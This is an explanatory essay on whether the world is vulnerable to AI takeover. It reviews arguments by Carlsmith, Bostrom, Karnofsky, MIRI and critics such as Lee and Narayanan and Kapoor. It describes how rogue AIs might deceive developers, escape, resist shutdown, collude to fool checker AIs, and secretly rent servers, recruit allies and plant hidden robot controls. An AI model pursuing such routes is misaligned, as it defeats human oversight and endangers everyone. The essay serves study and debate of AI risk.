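# Is the World Vulnerable to AI Takeover? Computer Security, Physical Security and Human Resistance

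## What it means for the world to be vulnerable to takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain power over humanity that people did not intend to give and cannot take back. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for policymakers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists several laws and codes that mention this risk, including California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to report incidents such as losing control of an AI system.

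The world is vulnerable to AI takeover to the extent that its defences would fail to stop an AI that tried to take control. These defences are computer security, locked doors and guarded sites, the AI's need for human workers to keep power stations and chip factories running, and people's ability to notice an attack and fight back. Much of the debate is about whether an AI would ever want power, which is a separate question.

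### Takeover, extinction and recoverable damage

Writers define takeover slightly differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers the phrase "loss of control". In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he calls an AI rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or escaping from the computers it is supposed to run on. Control is lost when so many AIs have gone rogue, and people have so thoroughly failed to correct them, that the rogue AIs hold most of the world's power and humans are "sidelined, or dead". He is wary of the word "takeover" because it suggests a single planned coup. Many AIs with different aims could go rogue separately, continue to fight and trade with one another, and still hold all the power between them. Humans became the dominant species in much this way, without any one group organising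 it. This uncoordinated outcome also counts as takeover, since it would leave people no better off than a planned coup.

Power that people willingly give an AI, as when a company makes one its chief executive, does not count as takeover. But Carlsmith points out that giving AIs power this way makes later rogue behaviour more effective. He places scenarios on a spectrum. At one end, an AI escapes from a secure laboratory and seizes everything. At the other, AIs stop obeying only after people have put them in charge of companies, courts and armies.

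An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the disempowerment of humanity and the destruction of its long-term potential as two separate steps. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways of losing power. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people can no longer secure food, shelter and other things a decent life requires. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. A takeover brings disenfranchisement more or less by definition, but whether it also brings incapacitation depends on what the AIs then do. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is still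 speculative.

Estimates of how many people would die in an AI takeover are largely guesswork, with no data behind them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who calls the topic very speculative, puts the chance of extinction at about 25% if a takeover happens. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average about half of everyone alive is killed. He argues that AIs with all the power and no interest in people would kill them as a by-product of industrial growth. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for doing so might be enough. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than die passively as factories spread around them.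 The two disagree about what would follow a takeover, but both allow that most people could survive one.

Damage that is very great but not permanent falls just outside the definition of takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between costly and impossible as the critical distinction for planning a response. An AI that shut down a continent's payment systems for a month, until engineers removed it, would have caused an enormous disaster but would not have taken over. Stix and colleagues call this "bounded" loss of control. Their most severe category, "strict" loss of control, covers the permanent cases, and their main example is extinction. They set aside human disempowerment, in which humanity survives but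 is powerless, as too uncertain. That is reasonable for a planning document, but it excludes the outcome that matters most here.

These distinctions affect how to judge a defence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and stress that avoiding one does not show that humanity has avoided the others. A remote settlement with years of stored food makes extinction less likely but does nothing to stop AIs from running the rest of the planet. Backups and spare transformers can help people recover from a wrecked power grid, but an AI that gained power quietly might have no reason to wreck the grid. Greenblatt thinks that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to win otherwise, and that failed attempts could also kill many people. A defence that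 lowers the odds of takeover may therefore do little to reduce the casualties of an attempt.

### Global vulnerability conditions

The second essay in Carlsmith's series defines vulnerability more precisely. Humanity is in a global vulnerability condition when it keeps its power only because its active efforts to restrict the AIs' options are working, because the AIs choose not to seek power despite having a real chance of getting it, or because of some mixture of the two. A bank is similarly vulnerable, even if nobody ever steals from it, when only a working lock keeps its staff from emptying the vault, or when only the clerks' honesty keeps them from taking cash from an open drawer.

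The world would remain vulnerable in Carlsmith's sense even if a laboratory held a dangerous system behind excellent defences for years, because his test is what an AI could do if people made no effort to restrict it. He has a separate, more worrying category for cases where the AI could get past the defences and only its motives hold it back.

Stix and colleagues reached a similar idea in a different way. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough access, resources and capability to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be a bad motive, but an ordinary malfunction would also be enough, so on their account the danger would remain even if the problem of giving AIs the right goals were solved.

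One of Carlsmith's distinctions is between local and global vulnerability. Suppose an AI that handles a company's accounts could steal a modest sum if nobody watched it, but could do nothing worse. This vulnerability is local because only the company is exposed, and people can learn from the theft if someone catches it. It would be global if the same AI, left unwatched, could escape and would have a real chance of taking over, because people might then never get to correct the failure.

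Carlsmith calls takeover easy when an attempt would very probably succeed, and non-easy when it has only some real chance. He illustrates the non-easy case with robbing the local drug store. Many people "could" do it, in the sense that they might get away with it, but the difficulty is part of what deters them. The distinction matters for an AI's incentives, since an AI that is nearly certain to win can ignore the consequences of losing. It also matters for humanity, because when the odds of success are low, the most likely result of an attempt is a failure that people survive and learn from, known in the field as a warning shot.

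The world's vulnerability also depends on how many AIs a takeover would need. Carlsmith's simplest way of counting treats each running copy of a model as a separate AI. If a single copy could escape and seize power on its own, the world's safety depends on how that copy behaves. If an AI at company A could succeed only with help from an AI at company B, the world has some protection, because company B may have trained its AI differently and that AI may refuse. This protection is weaker if the two companies use similar methods, and weaker still if the AIs are copies of the same model, because copies are likely to share the same faults.

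When a takeover does need several AIs, they could act with or without coordination. They would be coordinating if a company used one AI to check another's work for signs of trouble, and the checker recognised the trouble but approved the work anyway. In an uncoordinated case, company A's model goes rogue, people turn to company B's model for help in stopping it, and B's model then goes rogue for its own reasons. Coordination also requires that the AIs can make a deal and that each gains enough from it, even after sharing the gains with partners who want different things. Uncoordinated failure also requires several AIs to go wrong within a short period, since a long gap would give people time to deal with them one by one. The two cases can overlap, because one AI's open rebellion might lead others to join in without any prior agreement.

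The extreme case is a vulnerability that is global, easy and dependent on one AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Much of the early writing on AI risk assumed that the first superintelligent AI, one far better than human experts at nearly every mental task, would have such an advantage. Carlsmith finds that "disturbingly plausible" if AI abilities increase very fast, but far from obvious, and he thinks humanity may well be able to avoid it. By the time the first superintelligence appeared, slightly weaker AIs would already exist, some of them in the same laboratory, where they could have spent months improving its security. Rival developers would also have strong systems.

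Carlsmith's optimism, however, relies on other powerful AIs acting as a check, and those AIs might also go rogue. A world without a single dominant AI would then be safe only as long as the AIs guarding it neither collude nor fail at the same time. He therefore thinks that the weaker kinds of vulnerability will be much harder to avoid, and that AI development is on course for at least one of them. He names some safeguards that do not have this problem: AI tools that do not pursue long-term goals, technologies whose behaviour people can verify, humans with their existing power and infrastructure, and contexts in which defending is easier than attacking. How much protection these can provide is an empirical question that the essay does not try to settle.

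### Which AI, and which world?

People who disagree about AI takeover are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether today's AI could take over today's world, whether a future AI could take over today's world, or whether a future AI could take over the world as it will be when that AI exists.

The world does not appear to be vulnerable to takeover by today's AI, but that could change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected this robustness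 to increase substantially within months. Its evaluators had unusual access to private information, although companies could redact material and could have withdrawn without public notice. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the evidence as concerning component abilities, such as copying oneself to new machines or resisting shutdown, rather than the ability to bring about a full loss of control.

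Putting a future AI into today's world is a useful thought experiment for testing existing defences, even though the situation will never occur. Carlsmith tries this with a "minimal" superintelligence, one that barely qualifies as superintelligent. He supposes that reasonably competent people contain it, monitor it and prevent it from improving itself further, and asks whether it could still take over with near certainty. He leaves the question open, but his best guess is that it would cut through the best present-day efforts to stop it escaping "like butter", and that several routes to takeover would then become plausible. He is more confident about the escape than about what follows, and people who dispute the danger often accept that an AI could escape but reject the idea that it could then take over.

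What will happen depends on how a future AI fares against the world of its own time, and the other two answers do little to settle that. The world could become harder to attack if people use AI to find and repair weaknesses before anything hostile exploits them. It could also become easier to attack if AI systems are given more access. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put these systems into increasingly sensitive work, with wider permissions. Carlsmith remarks that an AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work is much better placed to sabotage it. Someone can therefore believe that a superintelligence would defeat the defences of 2026 and still expect humanity to keep control, or believe that those defences would hold and still expect humanity to lose control later.

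### How an intruder moves through a network

The argument about defences draws heavily on computer security, and a made-up break-in at a hospital can introduce most of the vocabulary. An intruder sends the staff a message that looks as if it came from the technical department, and one nurse types in a password. The intruder now controls a single ordinary account, which gives them little access. They search the network and find an old machine with a known flaw. The software's maker released a patch, an update that fixes the flaw, months ago, but nobody at the hospital installed it. The machine holds an administrator's password, which lets the intruder read patient records and delete the backups.

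If the hospital had installed every patch, the intruder might have needed a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. The name means that the maker has had zero days to repair it. Zero-days take skill to find, so ordinary criminals mostly rely on careless passwords and late updates. If an AI could find zero-days with little effort, attackers would rely less on such lapses.

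Even so, some of the hospital's equipment may be out of reach. The computer that controls a radiotherapy machine may be air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other network. An intruder then needs another way in, such as a person who carries in an infected memory stick. The hospital might also split its network into sections, require a second code at each login, raise an alarm when an account behaves oddly, and keep one set of backups offline. This approach, called defence in depth, uses several independent layers so that breaking one does not give the attacker everything. AI developers use the same term for their own safeguards because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, no combination of them is perfectly reliable. The layers must be independent for this to work. If one administrator's password opens all of them, the hospital has only one layer,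 and the same would be true of a laboratory that used copies of a single AI model to monitor every way in.

Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage over time depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Defenders do well if a skilled person takes a month to find a flaw that can be repaired everywhere in a day, but badly if software finds flaws within minutes and hospitals still take months to install patches.

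An AI attempting takeover would face many networks like this one, along with other obstacles, and there are roughly four views on how it would fare. Some hold that a sufficiently capable AI, or a large number of them working together, could defeat humanity even if it began with only access to computers. Others think existing defences make takeover very hard, because an AI would have to overcome security, physical barriers, its dependence on human labour and human resistance, and do so before anyone could respond. A third group accepts that today's defences would not hold against a future AI but expects defenders, using AI of their own, to improve as fast as attackers. A fourth thinks it matters little whether an AI could break in. A paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, whose abstract is quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that people could lose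 their influence step by step as machines replace them in the economy and in government, without any AI making a coordinated grab for power.

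## The case that a capable AI could defeat humanity

People who believe that an AI could defeat humanity from inside a computer usually give one of two arguments. The first is that an AI much more intelligent than people would find a way to win, much as a good chess program beats any human player. The second is that hundreds of millions of AIs could win by working together, even if each were no cleverer than a capable office worker. The second argument could hold even if greater intelligence didn't bring greater power.

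### The argument from superior intelligence

The argument starts with Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009). He wrote that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, which produced every invention and scientific theory, and not because of special strength or sharp teeth. A machine that thought much better should therefore end up with much more power. His 2014 book of the same title makes this idea more specific by describing six "cognitive superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises. An AI could improve its own intelligence, plan towards distant goals against opposition, manipulate people, break into computers to steal money and hardware, invent weapons and surveillance technology, and earn the money to pay for all this.

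For Bostrom, an AI has the hacking superpower only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined, including every security firm and intelligence agency. An AI with all six superpowers would win almost by definition, so the dispute is about whether any AI could get that far ahead. Bostrom thinks one could, because some abilities can produce others. For example, an AI that is very good at AI research can give itself the social skills it lacks. In his scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve its own design, until it is doing most of the design work and its abilities improve rapidly. It then makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly, and escapes from its developers if it has to. It acts openly only when it is ready, perhaps by killing people at the outset so that nobody can resist.

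The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing Bostrom's book, objected to the inference that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans evolved had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse. Davis asks whether the comparison might be more like an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has a much larger brain but no particular control over the mouse.

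Readers in the group added that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people now but had very little power by modern standards. Humans became more powerful because each generation passed on a growing stock of knowledge and tools. This weakens the claim that intelligence alone is enough, but it offers little reassurance about AI, because an AI trained on most of what people have written starts with much of that stock, and its copies can share what they learn far faster than humans teach their children.

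The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, say that a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the world champion. Someone who plays Stockfish, the strongest of those programs, can be sure of losing but can't say how, because anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it does. They think the same is true of a conflict with a superintelligence, and that our inability to say how it would win is no evidence that it would lose.

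This is a problem for defenders, who normally list possible attacks and prepare for each. MIRI's *The Problem* says that people could anticipate a hundred new kinds of attack and "still not have scratched the surface". The attacker could also prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to work. Security engineers face a milder form of this problem, since they have to check every way into a system and an intruder needs only one.

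MIRI also argues that a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Such a nation would do about 190 years of thinking every week. MIRI expects the superintelligence to win because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

MIRI accepts that thinking is only part of developing technology. Experiments would still slow an AI down, just as traffic and checkout queues limit how much time a faster car saves on grocery shopping. But MIRI argues that a fast-thinking AI would work like the designers of space probes, who plan and simulate at length because every real test is expensive. It would also favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, since experiments on small things finish sooner. Until its technology was ready, it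 would stay hidden or make itself indispensable.

The chess comparison is a good warning against complacency, but it does not prove that humanity would lose. A chess program begins with as many pieces as its opponent, sees the whole board, and can practise against itself millions of times. An AI on a company's servers would begin with no factories or soldiers, and it could not rehearse a war. Even the best chess program loses to a decent player if it starts with too few pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a smart AI would fix this disadvantage before anyone knew there was a contest. That may be right, but the outcome would then depend on how much an AI could build up unnoticed and how quickly, and chess provides no evidence about either.

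According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed. The book describes one way that humanity might lose, but in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, part of its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say the technologies in that story are speculative best guesses. This is consistent with their view that the actual method is unpredictable. Flaws in the story therefore don't refute their argument, but a convincing story isn't much evidence for it either.

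### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, considers AIs that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and do it about as well. He assumes that these AIs want to attack and that they coordinate with each other, but he doesn't address why they might want to attack.

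He begins by working out how many of these AIs there would be. Training an AI, the one-off computation that creates it, takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Once training is over, the owner can therefore use the same hardware to run a great many copies. Computing work is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP for every second it runs:

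10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

The computation used to create the AI would thus be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion. He gives a range of 5 to 10%, and adds that the copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. If anything, these comparisons understate the labor available, because the copies don't sleep and could each work three eight-hour shifts a day.

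These figures come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecasting model that predates today's AI systems and estimates the computation a human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky chose values consistent with such an AI arriving around 2036. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the computing power used for training would run only about 30 million copies. He notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would raise the total number of copies, because training would take much more computation and leave more hardware to run them on.

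Conversely, if human-level AI arrives sooner and takes less computation to train, its owner will have less hardware and the first population will be smaller. 10³⁰ FLOP is a very large amount of computation. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that the chips OpenAI used to run its models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ FLOP would take more than 270 years.

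### The arithmetic with recent figures

Chip counts now allow a better estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, measures hardware in "H100 equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Denain and his colleagues put OpenAI's hardware for running models at about 480,000 of these. Their figure of 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, enough to run 1.2 million copies at Karnofsky's rate. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the higher rate that many people use for the human brain, it would run only about 100,000.

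Denain and his colleagues prefer to count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, because this does not rely on guesses about the brain. From OpenAI's hardware and its reported usage, they estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to some 80 million people. On software tasks that METR had timed, however, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, it would equal between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Combining the two methods, they settle on 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

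The world has much more hardware than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold or delivered at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to January 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the total tripled during 2025, so about 10 million were new that year. Epoch AI also finds that the amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through 2026, the world would add another 25 million that year, for a total of about 40 million. The table applies both ways of counting to these amounts.

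| Hardware | H100 equivalents | Copies at Karnofsky's running cost | Digital workers by token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single data centre, June 2025 | 300,000 | 0.7 million | 4 million |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 480,000 | 1.2 million | 7 million |
| World total, January 2026 | 15 million | 36 million | 220 million |
| World total, end of 2026, if growth continued | 40 million | 100 million | 580 million |

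By token count, the world's chips could do the work of about 4% of the working-age population at the start of 2026, and perhaps 12% by the end of the year. That is close to Karnofsky's result, a decade ahead of his date, but the uncertainty is huge. Applying the 90% range to the January total gives between 12 million and 9 billion workers. The count also covers only tasks AI could already do in 2025. Denain and his colleagues stress that 7 million digital workers could not have replaced 7 million people.

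Running costs are falling too. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. This drop cannot simply be multiplied by the growth in hardware, because cheaper chips account for part of it and companies tend to spend the savings on more demanding models. Still, it suggests that a count based on GPT-5 will soon be too low for any AI of similar ability.

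The new figures also affect who would own the hardware. In Karnofsky's version, one company trains the AI and could run all 300 million copies itself. In 2025, a single leading company had enough hardware to run a few million AI workers. Running hundreds of millions took nearly every AI chip in the world, and the leading AI companies were using less than half of those chips. A hostile population of that size would have to include AIs working for many rival owners, or one group of AIs would have to take over much of the hardware belonging to others. Karnofsky's argument already requires one of these to happen at a later stage, but the recent figures mean it would have to happen sooner.

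### How the AIs would become safe from shutdown

Karnofsky expects the AIs' owners to do most of the early work themselves. A company with millions of human-level AIs would use them to earn money, for instance by developing new products or trading on financial markets, and to find ways of running AI more cheaply. It would spend the earnings on more hardware and could run more of the cheaper AIs on it, so their number could grow into the billions. Other companies would start using AIs for management decisions, and perhaps to operate vehicles, robots and military drones. The AIs would mostly behave well throughout, because good behaviour makes people want more of them.

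The AIs would still have a serious weakness, because most of the servers would be in a limited number of places, where people who realised what was happening could attack them or switch them off. So the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property under their control where they could run servers and factories without interference.

He suggests several ways of getting one. The AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment after a takeover, and give them money to rent servers and buy buildings. These would officially belong to people, so the authorities might see nothing wrong. An AI could even rent servers by posing as a customer, since nobody has to turn up in person. Renting is not unusual. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of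 their computing power. The AIs could also exploit security holes in a company's own systems, so that they appeared to be working for the company while using its servers for themselves. If AIs already operated enough military equipment, they might defend some territory openly or make a deal with a government.

A headquarters could be small. By the token count, the biggest data centre of June 2025 could already have run about 4 million AI workers, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has been doubling every seven months. From such a base the AIs could earn money, develop weapons and recruit more people. They could also help manufacture robots with hidden controls that would let AIs take them over later. Governments might eventually consider the headquarters too dangerous to attack, as many small countries are today. They might also put off a decision because its purpose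 remained unclear. Once the AIs were ready to fight, AIs elsewhere would join in or stop doing useful work, and people would lose the labour they had come to depend on.

Some of these steps work only if AIs cooperate, and others only if security fails. Earning money and making AI cheaper require neither, because the owners want those results. Waiting quietly requires cooperation, since a single copy that reported the plan could ruin it. The final conflict requires cooperation on a much larger scale, among AIs that belong to rival companies and governments. Deceiving a company about what its servers are doing works only if security fails. Taking control of other people's weapons requires both conditions. Karnofsky thinks it might work if the attackers greatly outnumbered human security staff and could coordinate with the AIs meant to help that staff. Recruiting people to rent servers involves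 no break-in, but someone must fail to notice what the AIs are writing and where the money goes.

Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, most of the world's computing power would be available for other uses, and anyone who could rent or steal some of it could run many more AIs. He borrows Carl Shulman's description, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, and have them rent more servers while posing as an ordinary trading firm. In this scenario, security fails at the very start, when the AI breaks into the first servers. The AIs would also have less trouble cooperating, because they would all be copies of one.

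### Karnofsky's answers to four objections

Karnofsky argues that an AI without a body could still be dangerous, because it could pay or persuade people to act for it and could operate robots and military equipment from a distance. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, which most people would find alarming. But AIs would depend on our power supply, whereas people on another planet would have their own food and power. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares described AIs that never need to eat, and the host, Nate Hagens, replied that they do, in the form of electricity. Soares had also supposed that the AIs would be building their own infrastructure. Without it, they would need human workers to keep them running.

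Because of that dependence, people could try to stop the AIs by switching off the servers. Karnofsky admits this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to secure a safe base before anyone tried it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can we just pull the plug?*, add that companies are reluctant to turn off data centres that earn them money. They say that companies whose models had planned to steal their own weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, found reasons to dismiss each incident and carried on. A smarter AI would hide its plans, and by the time its operators noticed an escape, it might be running on stolen computers or protected by a hostile government. Both answers assume that the AI escapes unnoticed and then survives a search, and surviving the search was the harder part for the agents that METR examined in early 2026.

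Karnofsky responds to the objection that the many companies and governments with powerful AI would keep each other in check. He thinks this is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new weapons. But if AIs on all sides share an interest in defeating humans, he says, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of people, and the rivalry between their owners gives no protection. This is the weakest of his four answers, because it repeats the assumption that the AIs would join forces. He says little about how they would manage it, beyond remarking that they could open email accounts and write to each other, which would not give AIs from rival companies a reason to trust each other.

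Warning signs might also give people time to act. Karnofsky expects some, such as AIs caught stealing or lying, but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. MIRI adds that a cautious company might halt its own work after a scare while less cautious ones continued, and that shutting AI down becomes more expensive as the economy comes to rely on it. Karnofsky also compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. But many uprisings fail because some rebels move too early or inform on the others, and the government is better prepared the next time.

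### Whether so many new workers would be useful

Karnofsky's scenario also assumes that somebody could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within about a year. A critic who went through the scenario step by step in 2022 doubted this. A manager at a trading firm who suddenly received a million extra staff would have to decide what each should do, who should report to whom, and how to stop them from undoing each other's work. Simple, repetitive jobs, such as watching a city through drones, might absorb a million workers fairly easily, but office work is harder to divide up.

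The critic also questioned how much the extra work would be worth. A new drug or machine needs physical testing, factories, regulatory approval and customers before it earns anything, and a larger research staff speeds up only some of this. The first company's lead over its rivals might also last only six months to two years. If so, the AIs might have much less money for servers and property than Karnofsky supposes, at least at first.

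The critic accepted that several things might help with management. Some scientific research divides neatly into separate projects, companies would probably have years of practice with weaker AIs, and more capable AIs could supervise the rest. The doubts about testing and manufacturing are harder to answer, and they also apply to MIRI's nation of fast-thinking scientists. But they mainly affect how long a takeover would take. A slower build-up would give people more time to notice, but also more time to become dependent on the AIs.

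The critic still found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and did not think it required such large numbers. Governments competing over AI might use it first for military purposes and build fortified sites for it with their own power supplies, to protect it from foreign spies and missiles. Such a site would already have most of what Karnofsky's headquarters requires, and the AIs inside would not have had to deceive anyone to get it.

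## The case that existing defences make takeover very hard

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks the arguments from superior intelligence and from sheer numbers are wrong to conclude that a great deal of thinking would give AI control of the world. He expects AI to advance quickly, and he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody can design an AI that will predictably follow human values. But in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), he argues that they greatly overestimate what such an AI could do and underestimate how easily people could stay in control. He has made similar arguments since at least 2014, when Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* reported five reasons he had given at Vox.

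### Capability and power

A rogue AI would need workers, buildings, raw materials and weapons, all of which other people already control. Lee compares its position to that of scientists in the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the first nuclear weapons, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Enriching uranium took an industrial effort that only a government could organise, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman had no trouble staying in charge of people cleverer than they were. But these scientists wanted their own side to win, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if they had secretly worked together against the governments that employed them.

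The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability (how good it is at tasks) from its power (its ability to change its environment). An AI that designs excellent bridges but can't sign a contract, move money or give orders is very capable but has very little power. The usual worry is that as AI becomes more capable it will gain power, and people will then lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent this by stopping capable AI from becoming powerful. People who expect superintelligence mostly assume that this is impossible, so they try to give the AI good goals instead.

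Legal authority is one obstacle to takeover. When a reader raised Karnofsky's scenario in the comments at Understanding AI, Lee supposed the AI had a trillion dollars and the labour of a million workers, and asked how it would build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would need a port and an airport first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops scattered around the world could produce small arms, but a global war also takes heavy weapons. Lee concluded that anyone who tried this would be "noticed and stopped" long before they threatened the world.

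This works well against a secret arms factory but less well against an ordinary factory. Karnofsky's AIs would have human allies to meet the officials, and they could build delivery robots that people wanted to buy. Production workers would have nothing to report unless they found the hidden controls.

An AI would also have to win people's trust. A reply in the discussion of another of Lee's essays at Understanding AI points out that people are easiest to persuade when they already know and trust the speaker, preferably face to face. An AI starts with neither advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They complain that subjects in existing tests of AI persuasion had little or nothing to lose. In one test, the most they stood to lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

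But an AI could use the trust people already place in machines. A reader at Understanding AI gave the example of Amazon warehouse workers, who follow a computer's instructions about which items to collect and pack. An AI that controlled the computer could send goods anywhere without persuading anyone. The same reader suggested that an AI could use a navigation service to send drivers into traffic jams. The reply was that it is hard to see how traffic jams and swarms of toy drones would lead to world takeover. That seems right about these examples, but they also show that an AI may not need to recruit people who already follow a computer's instructions.

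### Knowledge that thinking cannot supply

The policy writer Dean Ball describes another limit in *2023* (2026). He expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, but he distinguishes intelligence from knowledge. He imagines a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain, and doubts that any intelligence could predict from a map of its mountains exactly where every river and lake will lie in fifty years. Scientists call such a process computationally irreducible, which means that no shortcut can predict the result faster than the process produces it. Ball thinks that cells, animals and economies often behave this way, so even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which take time and money.

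Some knowledge is also secret or has never been written down. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of the company's knowledge, and no single employee knows all of the rest. An AI trying to make its own chips would have to extract this knowledge from thousands of people.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems are so complex that nobody, however clever, can predict what training will produce. Lee applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence, arguing that living things, elections and wars would also be too complex for it to predict. He therefore doubts their guess that it would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life.

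Commenters at Understanding AI discussed how much testing an AI would need. One argued that simulations can't fully replace physical tests, since a simulated rocket can differ from the real one if a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a part. A reader replied that engineers can build a new kind of skyscraper without watching several prototypes collapse, because they can calculate from past data what will happen. An AI with all the world's engineering data might need very few tests. Both points seem correct, and together they suggest that an AI would do best with technology close to what people have already built. Ball and Lee's case is strong against an overnight leap to microscopic factories, but weaker against an AI that uses existing weapons. It is weaker still against an AI that is only trying to cause damage, since breaking a complicated system takes much less foresight than running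 one.

### Institutions that expect dishonesty

Banks, armies and governments have always had to deal with able people who wanted to cheat them. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025), Lee argues that the methods they use to limit the damage from scheming employees should work on scheming AIs too. A bank can guard against theft without knowing which clerk is a thief, by requiring two signatures for a large payment and using auditors who answer to somebody else. Hostile states have far greater resources than any thief and have spent decades trying to break into each other's networks and recruit each other's officials, but none has taken over the world.

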